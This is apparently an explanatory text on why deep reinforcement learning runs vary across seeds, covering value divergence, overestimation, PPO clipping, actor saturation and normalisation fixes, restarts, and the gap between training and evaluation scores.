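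With two seeds, the interval extended on average about 90% of the mean to either side, compared with 40% with three seeds and 22% with five. At three seeds, the algorithms' intervals overlapped for most of training, so the experiment could not establish how the algorithms ranked. Tomilin and colleagues conclude that most of the benefit comes from the first five seeds, and they use ten for their main results.

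The early narrowing from 40% to 22% is about what the extra runs alone would produce. Going from three runs to five halves the width of a standard confidence interval, even if the spread between runs stays the same.

With ten seeds, the size of the interval varies greatly between tasks. It is about 5% on two navigation tasks, where a simple round agent heads for a series of goals or circles a fixed point. It is about 30% when the same agent must push a block, when a six-legged robot must walk with some of its feet off the ground, and when a two-legged robot must step around hazards. Doubling the number of seeds to 20 should narrow an interval by about a third if the spread stays the same, but on the hardest tasks it remained at about 30%. Tomilin and colleagues attribute this to agents that occasionally fail to learn anything useful.

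On two tasks, pushing the block and reaching for a target with a robot arm, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20. The first three runs happened to score alike, and the next 17 varied much more. An experimenter who had stopped at three would have reported a misleadingly precise result.

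## How small differences grow during training

Rounding errors in the last digit left otherwise identical runs of DQN 12% apart on Breakout. Differences this small matter only if training amplifies them. Several parts of the training process can do this, and each has a standard remedy that only partly works.

### The agent collects its own data

Suppose the walking robot can either shuffle or stride, and striding earns more reward. If the policy strides 10% of the time, 1,000 attempts give the algorithm about 100 examples of striding. In one run, several early strides happen to end in falls, and the algorithm lowers the probability of striding to 1%. The next 1,000 attempts contain only about ten strides, so the algorithm has far less evidence that could correct its mistake.

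For a simple policy, in which a single weight sets the probability p of striding through the logistic function, we can calculate how much this slows learning. The expected update to that weight is proportional to

p(1 − p) · (R_stride − R_shuffle)

where the two R's are the average returns of the gaits. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.09 when p is 10% and 0.0099 when p is 1%. The unlucky run therefore learns about nine times more slowly than a run without the early falls, although striding is equally good in both. A run whose first strides succeed collects more examples of striding and speeds up. Two runs that differ by a handful of falls can end up with different gaits.

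The same loop can start late in training. Dasagi, Bruce and colleagues (2019) point out in *Ctrl-Z* that an agent keeps collecting useful data as long as it improves, but if its performance drops, its new data may be too poor for it to recover quickly.

An image classifier doesn't have this problem. A bad update makes it mislabel more photographs, but the next minibatch comes from the same collection, with the same correct labels, and is just as informative as it would have been otherwise. The classifier also has the same objective throughout training. For a reinforcement learning agent, the optimization target changes as the agent improves, as Henderson, Romoff and Pineau (2018) note in *Where Did My Optimum Go?*

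Exploration is the usual protection against the loop, because random actions keep some variety in the data. But random torques rarely produce a stride, so exploration doesn't guarantee that the robot will rediscover one. Recovery can be even harder if the network overfits to early data or its activations saturate.

### How bootstrapped values can diverge

Value estimates can go wrong even if the policy never changes. The danger comes from combining three things that Sutton and Barto, in their standard textbook on reinforcement learning, call the *deadly triad*: bootstrapping, *function approximation*, and *off-policy* learning. In function approximation, the same weights produce the estimates for many states, so an update for one state also changes the estimates for others. Off-policy learning uses data from a different policy than the one the algorithm is evaluating or improving.

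A two-state example by Tsitsiklis and Van Roy (1997) shows how the combination fails. A single weight w determines both estimates, with V(s₁) = w and V(s₂) = 2w. The first state always leads to the second and every reward is zero, so the correct weight is 0. If the algorithm updates only the first state, each update is

w ← w + α(γ · 2w − w) = w · [1 + α(2γ − 1)]

With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, every update multiplies w by 1.098. Hanna, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, uses these settings in lecture slides and starts at w = 10. The target for the first state is 19.8, so the first update raises w to 10.98. This also raises the estimate for the second state, which moves the target to 21.7 and increases the error from 9.8 to almost 10.8. After 100 updates, w is roughly 115,000, although the agent has never received any reward.

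Removing any one part of the triad stops the growth in this example. If each state had its own estimate, the first estimate would move towards 0.99 times the second and stop there. If the algorithm used the actual return as its target instead of bootstrapping, the target would always be 0 and w would shrink by 10% per update.

On-policy learning works because it updates the second state often enough. If the second state leads back to itself 90% of the time and otherwise ends the episode, an agent visits it about ten times for every visit to the first state. Starting from w = 10, the update for the first state adds about 1 to w and the ten updates for the second state subtract about 4, so w falls towards 0. If the algorithm instead updates both states equally often, w grows by about 5% per pair of updates.

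*Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, traces such failures to bootstrapping methods, which typically don't minimise a fixed objective, so there is no single error that every update reduces. On-policy data can guarantee convergence for linear value estimates like the one in this example. Neural networks are not linear, and *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, mentions a case in which on-policy training also diverged.

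### How often values diverge in deep networks

DQN combines all three parts of the triad, yet it learned to play many Atari games. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (2018), van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues tested how often its values diverge. They trained variants of DQN with 336 combinations of settings on 57 Atari games, three times each. They limited rewards to between −1 and 1 and set γ to 0.99, so no true value could exceed 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100 in size. They called any estimate beyond that limit *soft divergence*.

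No run diverged without limit, but soft divergence was common. It occurred in 61% of runs with plain Q-learning, which has no target network. It occurred in 94% of runs when the algorithm bootstrapped after a single step, and in 21% when it added up ten real rewards before using an estimate. Sampling surprising transitions from the replay buffer more often, which makes the data more off-policy, raised the rate from 52% to 77%.

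Estimates often grew to over a million and then fell back below 100. The two-state example behaves the same way if the algorithm learns a second number, u, along with w, so that V(s) = w(φ + u), where φ is 1 for the first state and 2 for the second. The estimates first grow and then settle at the correct value of 0. However, extra flexibility does not reliably help. Van Hasselt and colleagues expected larger networks to diverge less often, but with plain Q-learning, soft divergence rose from 53% of runs for the smallest networks to 67% for larger ones.

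Runs with unrealistic value estimates generally scored worse, though this is a correlation. Some agents played reasonably well with estimates around 1,000, probably because the estimates still ranked the actions roughly correctly. The larger networks also got the best results, even though soft divergence was more common in them. The runs lasted only 20 million frames, so the experiment covers early training better than late training.

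### Target networks and averaged weights

A target network slows divergence by keeping the targets fixed for many updates at a time. In the two-state example, suppose the algorithm computes the target from a copy of w that it refreshes every 100 updates. Between refreshes, w moves towards 1.98 times the copied value and stops there. It therefore roughly doubles every 100 updates instead of growing 11,500-fold, but it still diverges, as van Hasselt and colleagues point out.

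In the Atari experiments, the two variants in which a target network supplied the bootstrapped value had the least soft divergence. One of them, double Q-learning, had a rate of about 10%, which rose to 23% when the algorithm strongly favoured surprising transitions.

Many actor-critic algorithms use an average of past weights instead of an occasional copy. After an update, the target weights θ′ move a small fraction τ of the way towards the current weights θ:

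θ′ ← τθ + (1 − τ)θ′

*Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* (Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger, 2018) introduced TD3, which updates its target networks with τ = 0.005. At that rate, the target critic's weights take about 140 updates to move halfway to the critic's, so one bad update to the critic barely changes the targets.

Fujimoto and colleagues tested the effect on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. With a fixed policy, the critic's value estimates converged to similar levels no matter how fast the target network was updated. They did so even with no target network, but fluctuated more. When the policy was also learning from those estimates, fast-moving targets made them diverge wildly. Errors in the critic worsened the policy, which in turn made the critic less accurate.

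Averaging steadies the targets but not the agent's behaviour. TD3 also keeps an averaged copy of the actor, but uses it only to compute targets. The robot acts using the latest actor weights, with some exploration noise added to its actions, so a bad policy update immediately affects the experience the robot collects next.

### Why value estimates come out too high

DQN bootstraps from the highest estimate among the available actions. If the estimates contain random errors, the highest one tends to be an action whose error happens to be positive. This makes the target too high on average even when the individual errors average zero:

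E[max (Q(a) + ε_a)] ≥ max Q(a)

Suppose four joystick moves are each worth 50, and each estimate is independently 10 too high or 10 too low, with equal probability. The highest estimate is 60 unless all four are too low, which happens one time in 16. The highest estimate therefore averages 58.75, which is 8.75 too high.

Bootstrapping then passes most of this error back to the states that came before.

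*Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015) reports that DQN substantially overestimates action values in some Atari games. Fujimoto and colleagues found the same bias in DDPG, where the critic's estimates were clearly higher than the returns the policy earned on Hopper and on Walker2d, a two-legged robot. DDPG's actor gradually shifts towards actions with high estimated values, including those the critic overestimates, which reinforces the error at the next policy update.

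*Double Q-learning* uses one estimate to choose the action and another to evaluate it. In the joystick example, the second estimate's error doesn't affect which action the first one picks, so the target averages the correct 50. This works only to the extent that the two estimates are independent. Double DQN uses the target network as the second estimate, but that network is a delayed copy of the first network and shares many of its errors.

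*Deep Double Q-learning* (Nagarajan, White and Machado, 2025) trained two value functions on different minibatches and used each to evaluate the actions the other selected. The two share most of their network, so they are not fully independent. The method still overestimated action values less than Double DQN and scored higher on 47 of 57 Atari games, with five seeds per game.

TD3 and SAC train two critics and bootstrap from the lower estimate:

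target = r + γ · min(Q₁, Q₂)

Taking the minimum can push the estimate too low. Suppose an action is worth 50, and two independent critics are each equally likely to estimate it 10 too high or 10 too low. The lower estimate is 40 three times out of four and averages 45. Fujimoto and colleagues accept this because the policy tends to avoid underrated actions, so the error spreads less than overestimation does. But the agent may then avoid a good action and never collect the data that would correct the estimate. *Estimation Error Correction in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Deterministic Actor-Critic Methods* (2021) treats this underestimation as a problem.

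In ten runs per robot, removing the minimum over two critics from TD3 lowered the average return from 4,185 to 850 on Ant, from 3,305 to 1,837 on Hopper and from 4,565 to 2,579 on Walker2d. It made little difference on HalfCheetah, where the average return was 9,533 with the minimum and 9,793 without it. Even with the minimum, runs on Ant still varied widely. The full algorithm's best average return there was 4,372, with a standard deviation of about 1,000 between runs.

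### When one policy update is too large

A policy gradient gives the direction in which a small change should improve the return, but a large step in that direction can make the policy much worse. Suppose a batch of 2,048 steps contains two full episodes of walking, and one oversized update makes the robot fall after 50 steps. The algorithm then has to correct the gait using a batch that contains about 40 falls and no sustained walking.

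How far an update can safely go depends partly on how smoothly the return changes with the policy. *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients* (2018) plots the return around a policy for a simulated humanoid. The surface looks very noisy when plotted from few samples but well-behaved when plotted from many, so more data would help in such a case. But Wang, Herbert and Gao (2023), in *Fractal Landscapes in Policy Optimization*, argue that for some tasks the surface itself can be so jagged that it has no gradient to estimate.

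TRPO limits each update by keeping the new policy within a *trust region* around the old one. It caps the average KL divergence between them, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. PPO tries to get a similar effect more cheaply with its clipped objective:

min(ρÂ, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Â)

Here ρ is the action's new probability divided by its old one, and ε is commonly 0.2. If a good action's old probability was 10%, raising it above 12% does not improve the objective any further.

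The clip doesn't stop the probability from moving past the limit. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, point out that ρ is 1 at the start of each round of updates, so the clip has no effect on the first step. With a high learning rate, that step could raise the probability from 10% to 30%. The clip would then remove the incentive to raise it further, but wouldn't pull it back. In their experiments on a simulated humanoid, PPO's largest ratios consistently exceeded the limit, although the average KL divergence stayed small when the settings were well tuned.

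Limits on policy change also hold back large improvements, as Dasagi and colleagues note. They restrict how much the action probabilities change, but even a small change may greatly reduce the return. For example, a slightly different torque may be enough to tip a robot over.

Dasagi and colleagues instead let the policy change freely and undo updates that make it worse. Their method tests the agent for 20 episodes after every 30 episodes of training and compares the results with those of earlier saved versions. If a test episode of the current agent has less than about a 10% chance of beating one from an earlier version, the method restores the earlier version's weights. It improved DDPG on five of six simulated robot tasks and made no clear difference to TD3, which was already more stable. Rolling back can't rescue a run that never performed well, because there is no good version to restore.

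### How much of PPO's performance comes from clipping

The standard PPO program contains many details besides clipping, such as rescaling rewards, limiting changes in the value estimate, lowering the learning rate over time and choosing the starting weights in a particular way. Engstrom and colleagues trained PPO and TRPO with and without such details, and PPO with the details but without clipping. Each average in this table covers at least 80 agents.

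| Version | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the extra details | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |
| PPO without them | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| TRPO with similar details | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
| TRPO without them | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |
| PPO with tuned details but no clipping | 2,867 | 2,371 | 831 |

On Hopper, the implementation details added about 400 points to either algorithm's score, while switching between PPO and TRPO changed it by less than 100. Engstrom and colleagues conclude that the details account for most of PPO's advantage over TRPO. On Humanoid, however, TRPO beat PPO by 224 points when both used the details, and the 95% confidence intervals did not overlap, so their further claim that the choice of algorithm makes no significant difference once the details are the same is too strong.

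PPO without clipping did about as well as standard PPO on Humanoid, somewhat worse on Hopper and clearly worse on Walker2d. Removing clipping hurt performance much less than Schulman and colleagues reported in 2017. Tuning probably explains part of the difference. Engstrom and colleagues' search selected policy learning rates about five to eight times lower for the version without clipping than for standard PPO, and smaller steps, like clipping, can limit how much the policy changes in each update.

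These results mean that two programs described as PPO can behave quite differently. The results are averages, so they don't show whether the details also make runs more consistent.

### A deliberate spike in the learning rate

In *Training instability in deep learning follows low-dimensional dynamical principles*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested how training responds to a sudden disturbance. They trained PPO, SAC and TD3 on HalfCheetah and, 30% of the way through, multiplied the learning rate by ten for ten steps. The three algorithms had comparable returns before the spike, but afterwards PPO collapsed and did not recover, while SAC and TD3 kept learning.

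Zhang and colleagues suggest that randomness protects training, for example through SAC's bonus for varied actions. An earlier paper, *Understanding the impact of entropy on policy optimization* (2018), gives this idea some support. It found that more random policies can smooth the surface that the algorithm climbs. But the bonus cannot explain the HalfCheetah result on its own, because TD3 has no such bonus and did not collapse, while PPO had a small one and did.

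The replay buffer is another possible explanation, though the experiment did not isolate its effect. After a bad update, PPO learns only from data the damaged policy collects. SAC and TD3 had buffers of a million transitions, which still held all their experience from before the spike. Old data makes bootstrapped values less stable, but it may help an agent recover from a bad policy.

The result is hard to generalise from because the spike comparison covers one robot, and Zhang and colleagues do not state how many runs it includes. They formally define a collapse as irreversible when the score stays more than two standard deviations below its earlier level for 100 steps, a short time in runs of one to three million steps. In their wider tests, training often recovered from early disturbances but frequently collapsed for good after late ones. PPO also did worse than SAC and TD3 when the researchers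 added noise to the robot's actions, but SAC and TD3 were more sensitive to corrupted rewards.

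## Failed runs traced to the network, and normalisation

High variance might be inherent to reinforcement learning, since training can amplify small differences in many ways. An agent has to discover good behaviour through random exploration, and some runs are luckier than others. If rewards are sparse and the agent earns nothing until it reaches a goal, an agent that never gets there has nothing to learn from. Because agents collect their own data, early luck also has a *cascading effect*, which Nagarajan and colleagues argue makes deep reinforcement learning unusually sensitive to chance.

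These arguments explain why runs differ, but not why the differences are so large or why some runs never learn. Bjorck and colleagues examined such failed runs to find out whether the agents were unlucky or had a fixable flaw.

### Forty runs of an agent that learns from images

They used DrQ-v2, a leading agent at the time for controlling simulated robots from camera images. It builds on DDPG and explores by adding random noise to the actor's chosen action.

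Bjorck and colleagues picked the five DeepMind Control Suite tasks on which DrQ-v2's scores varied most relative to their mean, counting two versions of one task as one. In these tasks, a two-legged robot walks, a one-legged robot hops, an arm reaches for a target, a finger turns an object and a two-part pendulum swings upright. They trained the agent 40 times on each task, for 1,000 episodes per run.

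On the walking task, the mean return was 769 and the standard deviation was 350. Most runs learned to walk well and had similar scores. Several had made no progress after 500 episodes, and most of those had still made none after 1,000. A few failed runs are enough to produce figures like these. If four runs in five scored 950 and the rest scored 50, the mean would be 770 and the standard deviation would be 360.

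### Explanations that did not fit

The paired runs described earlier make it unlikely that bad starting weights caused the failures. Bjorck and colleagues trained ten pairs per task, and the correlation between partners fluctuated around zero throughout training. Ten pairs could miss a weak effect, but if bad starting weights made a run fail, its partner, which started from the same weights, should usually have failed too.

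Another possibility was that the tasks demand such precise control that an agent either finds the right policy early or gets nothing. To test this, the researchers replaced a growing share of trained policies' actions with random ones. Returns declined gradually instead of collapsing. Good policies therefore tolerate mistakes, although this doesn't prove that they are easy to find.

An agent that learns from images also has to learn useful visual features. Poor features could lead to poor behaviour, which would then supply poor images to learn from. The researchers tried to break this cycle by starting new runs with the visual layers of a successful one. The average standard deviation over the five tasks fell only from 181 to 174, and on the walking task it rose from 350 to 429. They also tried *self-supervised learning*, an extra exercise early in training that teaches the network to produce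 similar features for adjacent video frames. It raised the mean return slightly but didn't reliably reduce the spread.

Sparse rewards couldn't explain the failed walker runs either. The agent received some reward from the start in the runs the researchers examined closely, including one that never learned.

### Actions stuck at their limits

A robot's motors have a maximum torque, so control algorithms usually scale every action to lie between −1 and 1. The actor's last layer can output any number z, and the tanh function squashes it into that range:

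a = tanh(z)

To improve the actor, the algorithm works out how a change in each weight would affect the critic's estimate Q. By the chain rule, that gradient is

∂Q/∂θ = ∂Q/∂a · (1 − tanh²(z)) · ∂z/∂θ

The middle factor is the derivative of tanh. It shrinks rapidly as z moves away from zero.

| Output z of the last layer | Action tanh(z) | Derivative 1 − tanh²(z) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.762 | 0.42 |
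| 2 | 0.964 | 0.071 |
| 3 | 0.995 | 0.0099 |
| 5 | 0.9999 | 0.00018 |

Suppose the critic has learned that a gentler torque would keep the walker upright. If z is 5, the derivative reduces the critic's signal to about 0.02% of its strength before it reaches the actor's weights. The actor is *saturated*, meaning its outputs are on the flat part of the curve, where even a large change in z hardly changes the action.

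Bjorck and colleagues saw this pattern in the walking runs. All the runs seemed to start out saturated, with actions close to full torque in one direction or the other and very small actor gradients. Most left this state, and their returns then climbed steadily. In the failed runs, the average size of the actions stayed near 1 throughout training. These agents kept trying different actions, because DrQ-v2 adds its exploration noise after the tanh, but the actor could barely learn from the results.

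Saturation does more damage when the noise is added before the tanh, because the tanh then flattens the noise too. *Efficient On-policy Visual-RL via Stochastic Decoupled Policy Gradient* (2026) describes this problem and limits z before applying the tanh. In flight control, *Action-Increment-Constrained Policy Optimization for Smooth Online Adaptive Critic Flight Control* (2025) attributes saturation partly to a high learning rate that pushes the actor's weights too far, and calls the process irreversible. That is too strong as a general description, since most of the walkers recovered.

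### Scaling the last hidden features

Learning curves alone can't show that saturation causes failure, because a failing agent might become saturated for some other reason. A better test is to prevent saturation and see whether the failures disappear.

The last hidden layer of the actor produces a list of numbers, Λ, and the output z is a weighted sum of them. *Penultimate normalisation* divides the list by its length before computing z:

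Λₙ = Λ / ‖Λ‖

If a layer has two features, 30 and 40, and an output weight of 0.1 for each, then without normalisation z is 7 and the derivative is about 0.000003. Normalisation divides the features by the length of the feature vector, which is 50, giving 0.6 and 0.8. Then z is 0.14 and the derivative is 0.98. Normalisation therefore prevents large features from saturating the actor, although large output weights could still saturate it.

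The researchers also tried penalising large outputs by adding λz², summed over all the motors, to the actor's loss, with λ set to only 0.000001. Such a small penalty can work because the optimiser, Adam, adjusts its step to the size of recent gradients. When the critic's signal has almost vanished, the penalty can determine the direction of the update and pull z back towards zero.

They compared these two remedies with several others, using ten seeds per task. The averages cover all five tasks.

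| Change to the agent | Average mean return | Average standard deviation | Standard deviation on walking |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 405 | 181 | 350 |
| Penalty on large outputs | 468 | 100 | 15 |
| Penultimate normalisation, actor only | 478 | 84 | 8 |
| Penultimate normalisation, actor and critic | 568 | 92 | 7 |
| Layer normalisation | 507 | 142 | 14 |
| Direct limit on the actor's output | 438 | 85 | 17 |
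| Learning-rate warm-up | 384 | 169 | 423 |
| Gradient clipping at 1 | 351 | 188 | 425 |
| Gradient clipping at 10 | 326 | 197 | 426 |
| Spectral normalisation | 279 | 105 | 128 |
| Smaller starting weights in the last layers | 279 | 199 | 444 |

The results on the walking task are good evidence for the diagnosis because the penalty and penultimate normalisation work in different ways, yet both kept the actions away from their limits and nearly eliminated the spread. *Layer normalisation*, which shifts and rescales a layer's features to a standard mean and variance, also worked well on walking. It was less dependable on other tasks. The mean return on the pendulum task fell from 122 to 44, and the standard deviation on the reaching task rose from 167 to 297.

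Gradient clipping probably failed because it only shrinks large gradients, and the stalled actors' gradients were already too small. Warm-up, which raises the learning rate gradually over the first 10,000 steps, didn't prevent the failures either. Reducing the last layers' starting weights a hundredfold made z small at first, but the walking runs still varied widely, so z presumably grew during training. *Spectral normalisation*, which limits how strongly a layer can amplify its input, narrowed the spread but lowered the mean return from 405 to 279.

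Normalising the critic gives the actor a more consistent target. On the reaching task, the critic's value estimates swung wildly early in training without normalisation but rose steadily with it. Over the five tasks, adding normalisation to the critic raised the mean return from 478 to 568 but did not reduce the average standard deviation any further.

### The combined agent

Bjorck and colleagues then built an agent that combined penultimate-layer normalisation in both networks, the penalty and early self-supervised learning. They ran it 40 times on each task.

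| Task | Mean return, original | Mean return, combined | Standard deviation, original | Standard deviation, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-part pendulum | 122 | 228 | 76 | 59 |
| Finger turning an object | 279 | 654 | 221 | 183 |
| Hopping | 176 | 231 | 90 | 41 |
| Reaching | 678 | 893 | 167 | 120 |
| Walking | 769 | 964 | 350 | 6 |
| Average | 405 | 594 | 181 | 82 |

The average standard deviation fell by more than half, but the walking task accounts for about 70% of that reduction. Across the other four tasks, the average fell from 139 to 101, or roughly a quarter. The mean return rose on every task, so the lower variation did not come from worse performance.

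The combined agent also tolerated much higher learning rates. At 30 times the default rate, its mean return on the walking task was 960, compared with 26 for the original agent. On a wider set of 21 tasks, 16 of which had not been used in the design, the changes cut the average standard deviation by more than half. However, running and four-legged walking got worse at the default learning rate.

### Variance from sparse rewards

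Four of the five tasks with the largest remaining spread had sparse rewards, which is consistent with exploration being a matter of luck, but the algorithm also caused part of this variance. Like TD3 and SAC, DrQ-v2 bootstraps from the lower of two critics' estimates. When nearly every reward is zero and one critic outputs zero everywhere, the lower estimate is zero even if the other critic has begun to detect the goal. The targets then teach both critics to predict zero. Bjorck and colleagues found runs on a pendulum task that got stuck this way.

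They changed the critics' targets to use the average of the two estimates and kept the lower one for training the actor. Over four sparse tasks, the mean return rose from 690 to 788 and the average standard deviation fell from 248 to 143. When they also continued self-supervised learning throughout training, the mean return was 837 and the average standard deviation was 59. Using the average estimate for the actor as well made performance worse, and delaying training until the first reward did not help much.

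Each result comes from ten runs per task, so a single failure can greatly raise the standard deviation. On the pendulum task, the standard deviation was 24 with both changes, but 221 when the agent also waited for its first reward before training. One failed run could explain a difference that large, since nine runs scoring 830 and one scoring 0 give a standard deviation of about 260. An agent that fails one time in ten has a 35% chance of completing ten runs without a failure, so the very low figures may be partly luck. Still, across all 21 tasks, the average standard deviation for the agent with both sparse-reward changes was less than a third of the original.

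### The same fix in PPO and SAC

Bjorck and colleagues tested one agent on one collection of tasks, and warn that the best remedy probably depends on the algorithm. Tanaka and Mahmood ran a larger test in 2026. They added layer normalisation, penultimate normalisation or both to PPO and SAC on their 59 control tasks, with 100 runs per task, and measured how the median return and the gap between near-worst and near-best runs changed.

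For PPO, normalisation generally narrowed the gap or raised the median, and combining both types worked especially well on one task. For SAC, the gap mostly stayed the same or widened. The researchers kept each algorithm's default settings, so SAC might benefit more after retuning. PPO's hidden layers also used tanh, which can saturate, while SAC's used ReLU, which doesn't saturate for large positive inputs. This difference may explain why normalisation helped PPO more, but the experiment did not isolate its effect.

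SAC also squashes its actions with tanh, yet it seems to cope well with saturation. *Beyond Distributions* (2025) examined a SAC policy that was performing stably near the end of training and found that 46% of its sampled outputs, before squashing, were in regions where the derivative of tanh was below 0.05. A saturated output can be appropriate when the best action is full torque.

*Unthrottling the Tanh Jacobian in SAC* (Shamass, 2026) tested whether restoring the lost gradient would help on such a task. A cart has to stop at a target as quickly as possible, and the best strategy is full thrust in one direction, then full thrust in the other. Ordinary SAC averaged −31.6 over ten seeds, close to the best possible score of about −30.3. With an extra term that bypassed the derivative of tanh, the cart used nearly full thrust 99% of the time, but it rarely reversed at the right moment and scored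 −195.5. Restoring the gradient only when the action was already near its limit also failed, scoring −108.6.

This is a small experiment on a toy problem, but it helps explain why a fix for DrQ-v2 might do little for SAC. SAC's bonus for varied actions pushes the policy away from the limits, and DrQ-v2 has no such bonus. The danger seems to be that the agent gets stuck at the limits before it has learned which actions are good.

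### Runs that still differ after normalisation

Newer agents often have normalisation built in, but their runs can still vary widely. TD-MPC2 already used layer normalisation, and its average range was 18%. *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues, 2026) reports that several recent algorithms have average returns of 250 to 500 on the hopping task, with confidence intervals often half as large as the mean.

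They also found that normalised agents with high returns could behave very differently. In one example, three runs of the same algorithm on a running task began with a small hop, a walk and a medium-sized hop. To make runs more alike, they adjusted α, the weight of SAC's bonus for varied actions. In a simplified setting with a few discrete actions, the resulting policy chooses each action with probability proportional to

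exp(Q(s, a) / α)

Suppose one run values two actions at 10 and 8, and another values them at 8 and 10. With α = 0.5, each run picks its higher-valued action 98% of the time, so they almost always disagree. With α = 4, each picks it only 62% of the time, and the runs behave much more similarly. The method, called QED, therefore raises α where value estimates are uncertain and lowers it as they become more reliable. A run has no access to another run's estimates, so QED uses the disagreement between the run's own two critics as a substitute.

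On 18 control tasks with ten seeds each, QED reduced the divergence between policies by a factor of about 100. The spread in returns fell by up to 50% for MAD-SAC, which combines layer normalisation with extra training data from a learned model. It did not fall for SAC with layer normalisation alone, because individual runs still became unstable and failed. The researchers measured spread by the width of a confidence interval around the interquartile mean. This measure can hide a few bad runs, so the MAD-SAC result doesn't establish that failures became rare.

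More randomness also makes the agent consider actions for which it has little data, and the critic may greatly overestimate their value. At the strongest settings, average performance fell by about 5% for MAD-SAC and more than 10% for SAC.

### How much of the variance is inherent

Bjorck and colleagues conclude that high variance is "not necessarily inherent to RL". The walking results support them, because the combined agent still explored at random and learned from its own data, yet the standard deviation over 40 runs was only 6 on a mean of 964.

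Chance still matters more on some tasks than on others. The task of turning an object with a finger has sparse rewards, and even the best combination of changes left a standard deviation of 136 on a mean of 788. Some of that variation may come from unavoidable luck in finding the goal, but nobody has shown how much. The pendulum runs that got stuck predicting zero would also have looked like bad luck if the researchers had examined only the returns.

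An engineer whose agent fails on some seeds should therefore check for a flaw before attributing the failures to chance. For an agent like DrQ-v2, the engineer can record the average size of the actions and the actor's gradients during training. If the actions stay at their limits while the gradients and returns stay near zero, saturation is a likely cause. Normalising the last hidden features may then help, and it takes a few lines of code. For SAC, the same change may make no difference.

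## Restarting a run and resetting the network

An engineer who can't find the flaw behind a failed run can train again with a new seed and hope for a better result. This *whole-run restart* throws away everything the agent has learned. A *reset* is less drastic because it gives some or all of the network's weights new random values during a run but keeps the experience in the replay buffer.

"Reset" can also mean moving the agent to a new state in its environment, as it does in *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (2025). In that paper's tests on two simulated robots, each step had a 0.1% chance of returning the robot to a starting state, which got it out of positions where it was stuck. A related technique, start-state randomisation, begins episodes from varied situations. Both techniques change what the agent experiences without resetting its weights.

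### The chance that every run fails

Suppose each run fails with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that k runs all fail is then

p × p × … × p = pᵏ

If each run fails independently with probability p, the chance that all n runs fail is pⁿ. With p = 0.3, four runs bring this chance down to 0.3⁴ = 0.0081, which is below 1%. To bring it below a limit ε, the number of runs must exceed ln ε / ln p. With p = 0.9, getting below 1% takes 44 runs.

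| Chance that one run fails | Runs needed for a less than 1% chance that all fail | Average number of runs until one succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3 | 1.3 |
| 30% | 4 | 1.4 |
| 50% | 7 | 2 |
| 70% | 13 | 3.3 |
| 90% | 44 | 10 |

The last column applies if the engineer trains one agent at a time and stops at the first success, which takes 1/(1 − p) runs on average. Whether 44 runs are practical depends on the task. Tomilin and colleagues needed 13 minutes for a PPO run, and at that speed 44 runs would take about nine and a half hours. On a physical robot, every restart repeats all of the wear, and a run that takes weeks on a large cluster may be too expensive to repeat even once.

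The formula also requires the value of p for the specific task. Suppose an engineer measures an average failure rate of 30% over two tasks, but the rate is 10% on one and 50% on the other. The probability that four runs on the harder task all fail is 0.5⁴, or about 6%, nearly eight times the 0.8% calculated from the average rate.

New seeds don't help with a fault that all runs share. If there is a 5% chance that the reward function or the simulator contains a mistake that ruins every agent, the chance that all k runs fail is

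0.05 + 0.95 · pᵏ

which never falls below 5%, however many agents the engineer trains. The ten walking robots that all fall on the same patch of ice have a fault of this kind.

### Choosing the best of several runs

Restarts also require a test that distinguishes good agents from bad ones. Suppose 30% of runs produce a walker that falls on ice, but the test takes place on a dry floor. If the dry-floor score is unrelated to the fault, the best of ten walkers still has a 30% chance of falling on ice, the same as a walker chosen at random. If walkers with long strides score well on a dry floor but slip on ice, the highest scorer is more likely to fall on ice than one chosen at random. Even a test that covers the right conditions can miss a rare fault. A walker that falls in one episode out of 200 has an 86% chance of completing 30 test episodes without falling.

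The winner's score is also too high on average, because the agent that comes first was usually somewhat lucky in the test. Suppose ten agents all have a true average of 800 on an Atari game, with a standard deviation of 100 from game to game. If the engineer tests each on four games, the highest of the ten averages will be about 877, assuming roughly bell-shaped scores. With 100 games each, it will be about 815. Clary and colleagues point out that the bias grows with the number of agents and the variability of their scores, and shrinks with longer testing. One simple correction they list is to test the winner again and use only the new scores.

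They also warn against choosing the agent with the highest single score. Suppose one agent always scores 850 and another averages 800 with a standard deviation of 100. Over ten games, the second agent's best score will beat 850 about 97% of the time, so choosing by the highest score would nearly always select the agent that is worse on average and less consistent.

### Training scores and evaluation scores

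A score collected during training can poorly predict how the finished agent will perform. Dash (2026), in *Functional Graphs for Predicting and Explaining Goal Failure in Sparse Goal-Conditioned RL*, trained agents to move between squares on an empty 8 × 8 grid. Each episode had a starting square and a goal, and the agent earned a reward only if it reached the goal within 16 moves. Dash trained 20 agents with different seeds for 500 episodes each, then switched off exploration and tested every agent on all 4,032 combinations of start and goal.

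The average success rate in this evaluation was 0.44, but individual agents ranged from 0.26 to 0.67. Here are four of them:

| Seed | Success over all of training | Success in the last 100 training episodes | Success in evaluation | Evaluation rank out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.46 | 0.68 | 0.53 | 6 |
| 10 | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.48 | 8 |
| 11 | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.26 | 20 |
| 16 | 0.39 | 0.53 | 0.67 | 1 |

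Seed 7 had the best training score but ranked sixth in evaluation. Seed 11 came last in evaluation, although it had a higher training score than the agent that came first. Training scores were still somewhat useful, since their correlation with evaluation scores across the 20 seeds was about 0.5, and seed 7 scored above average in evaluation. But an engineer who chose an agent by training score would have picked seed 7, which scored 14 points below the best agent in evaluation.

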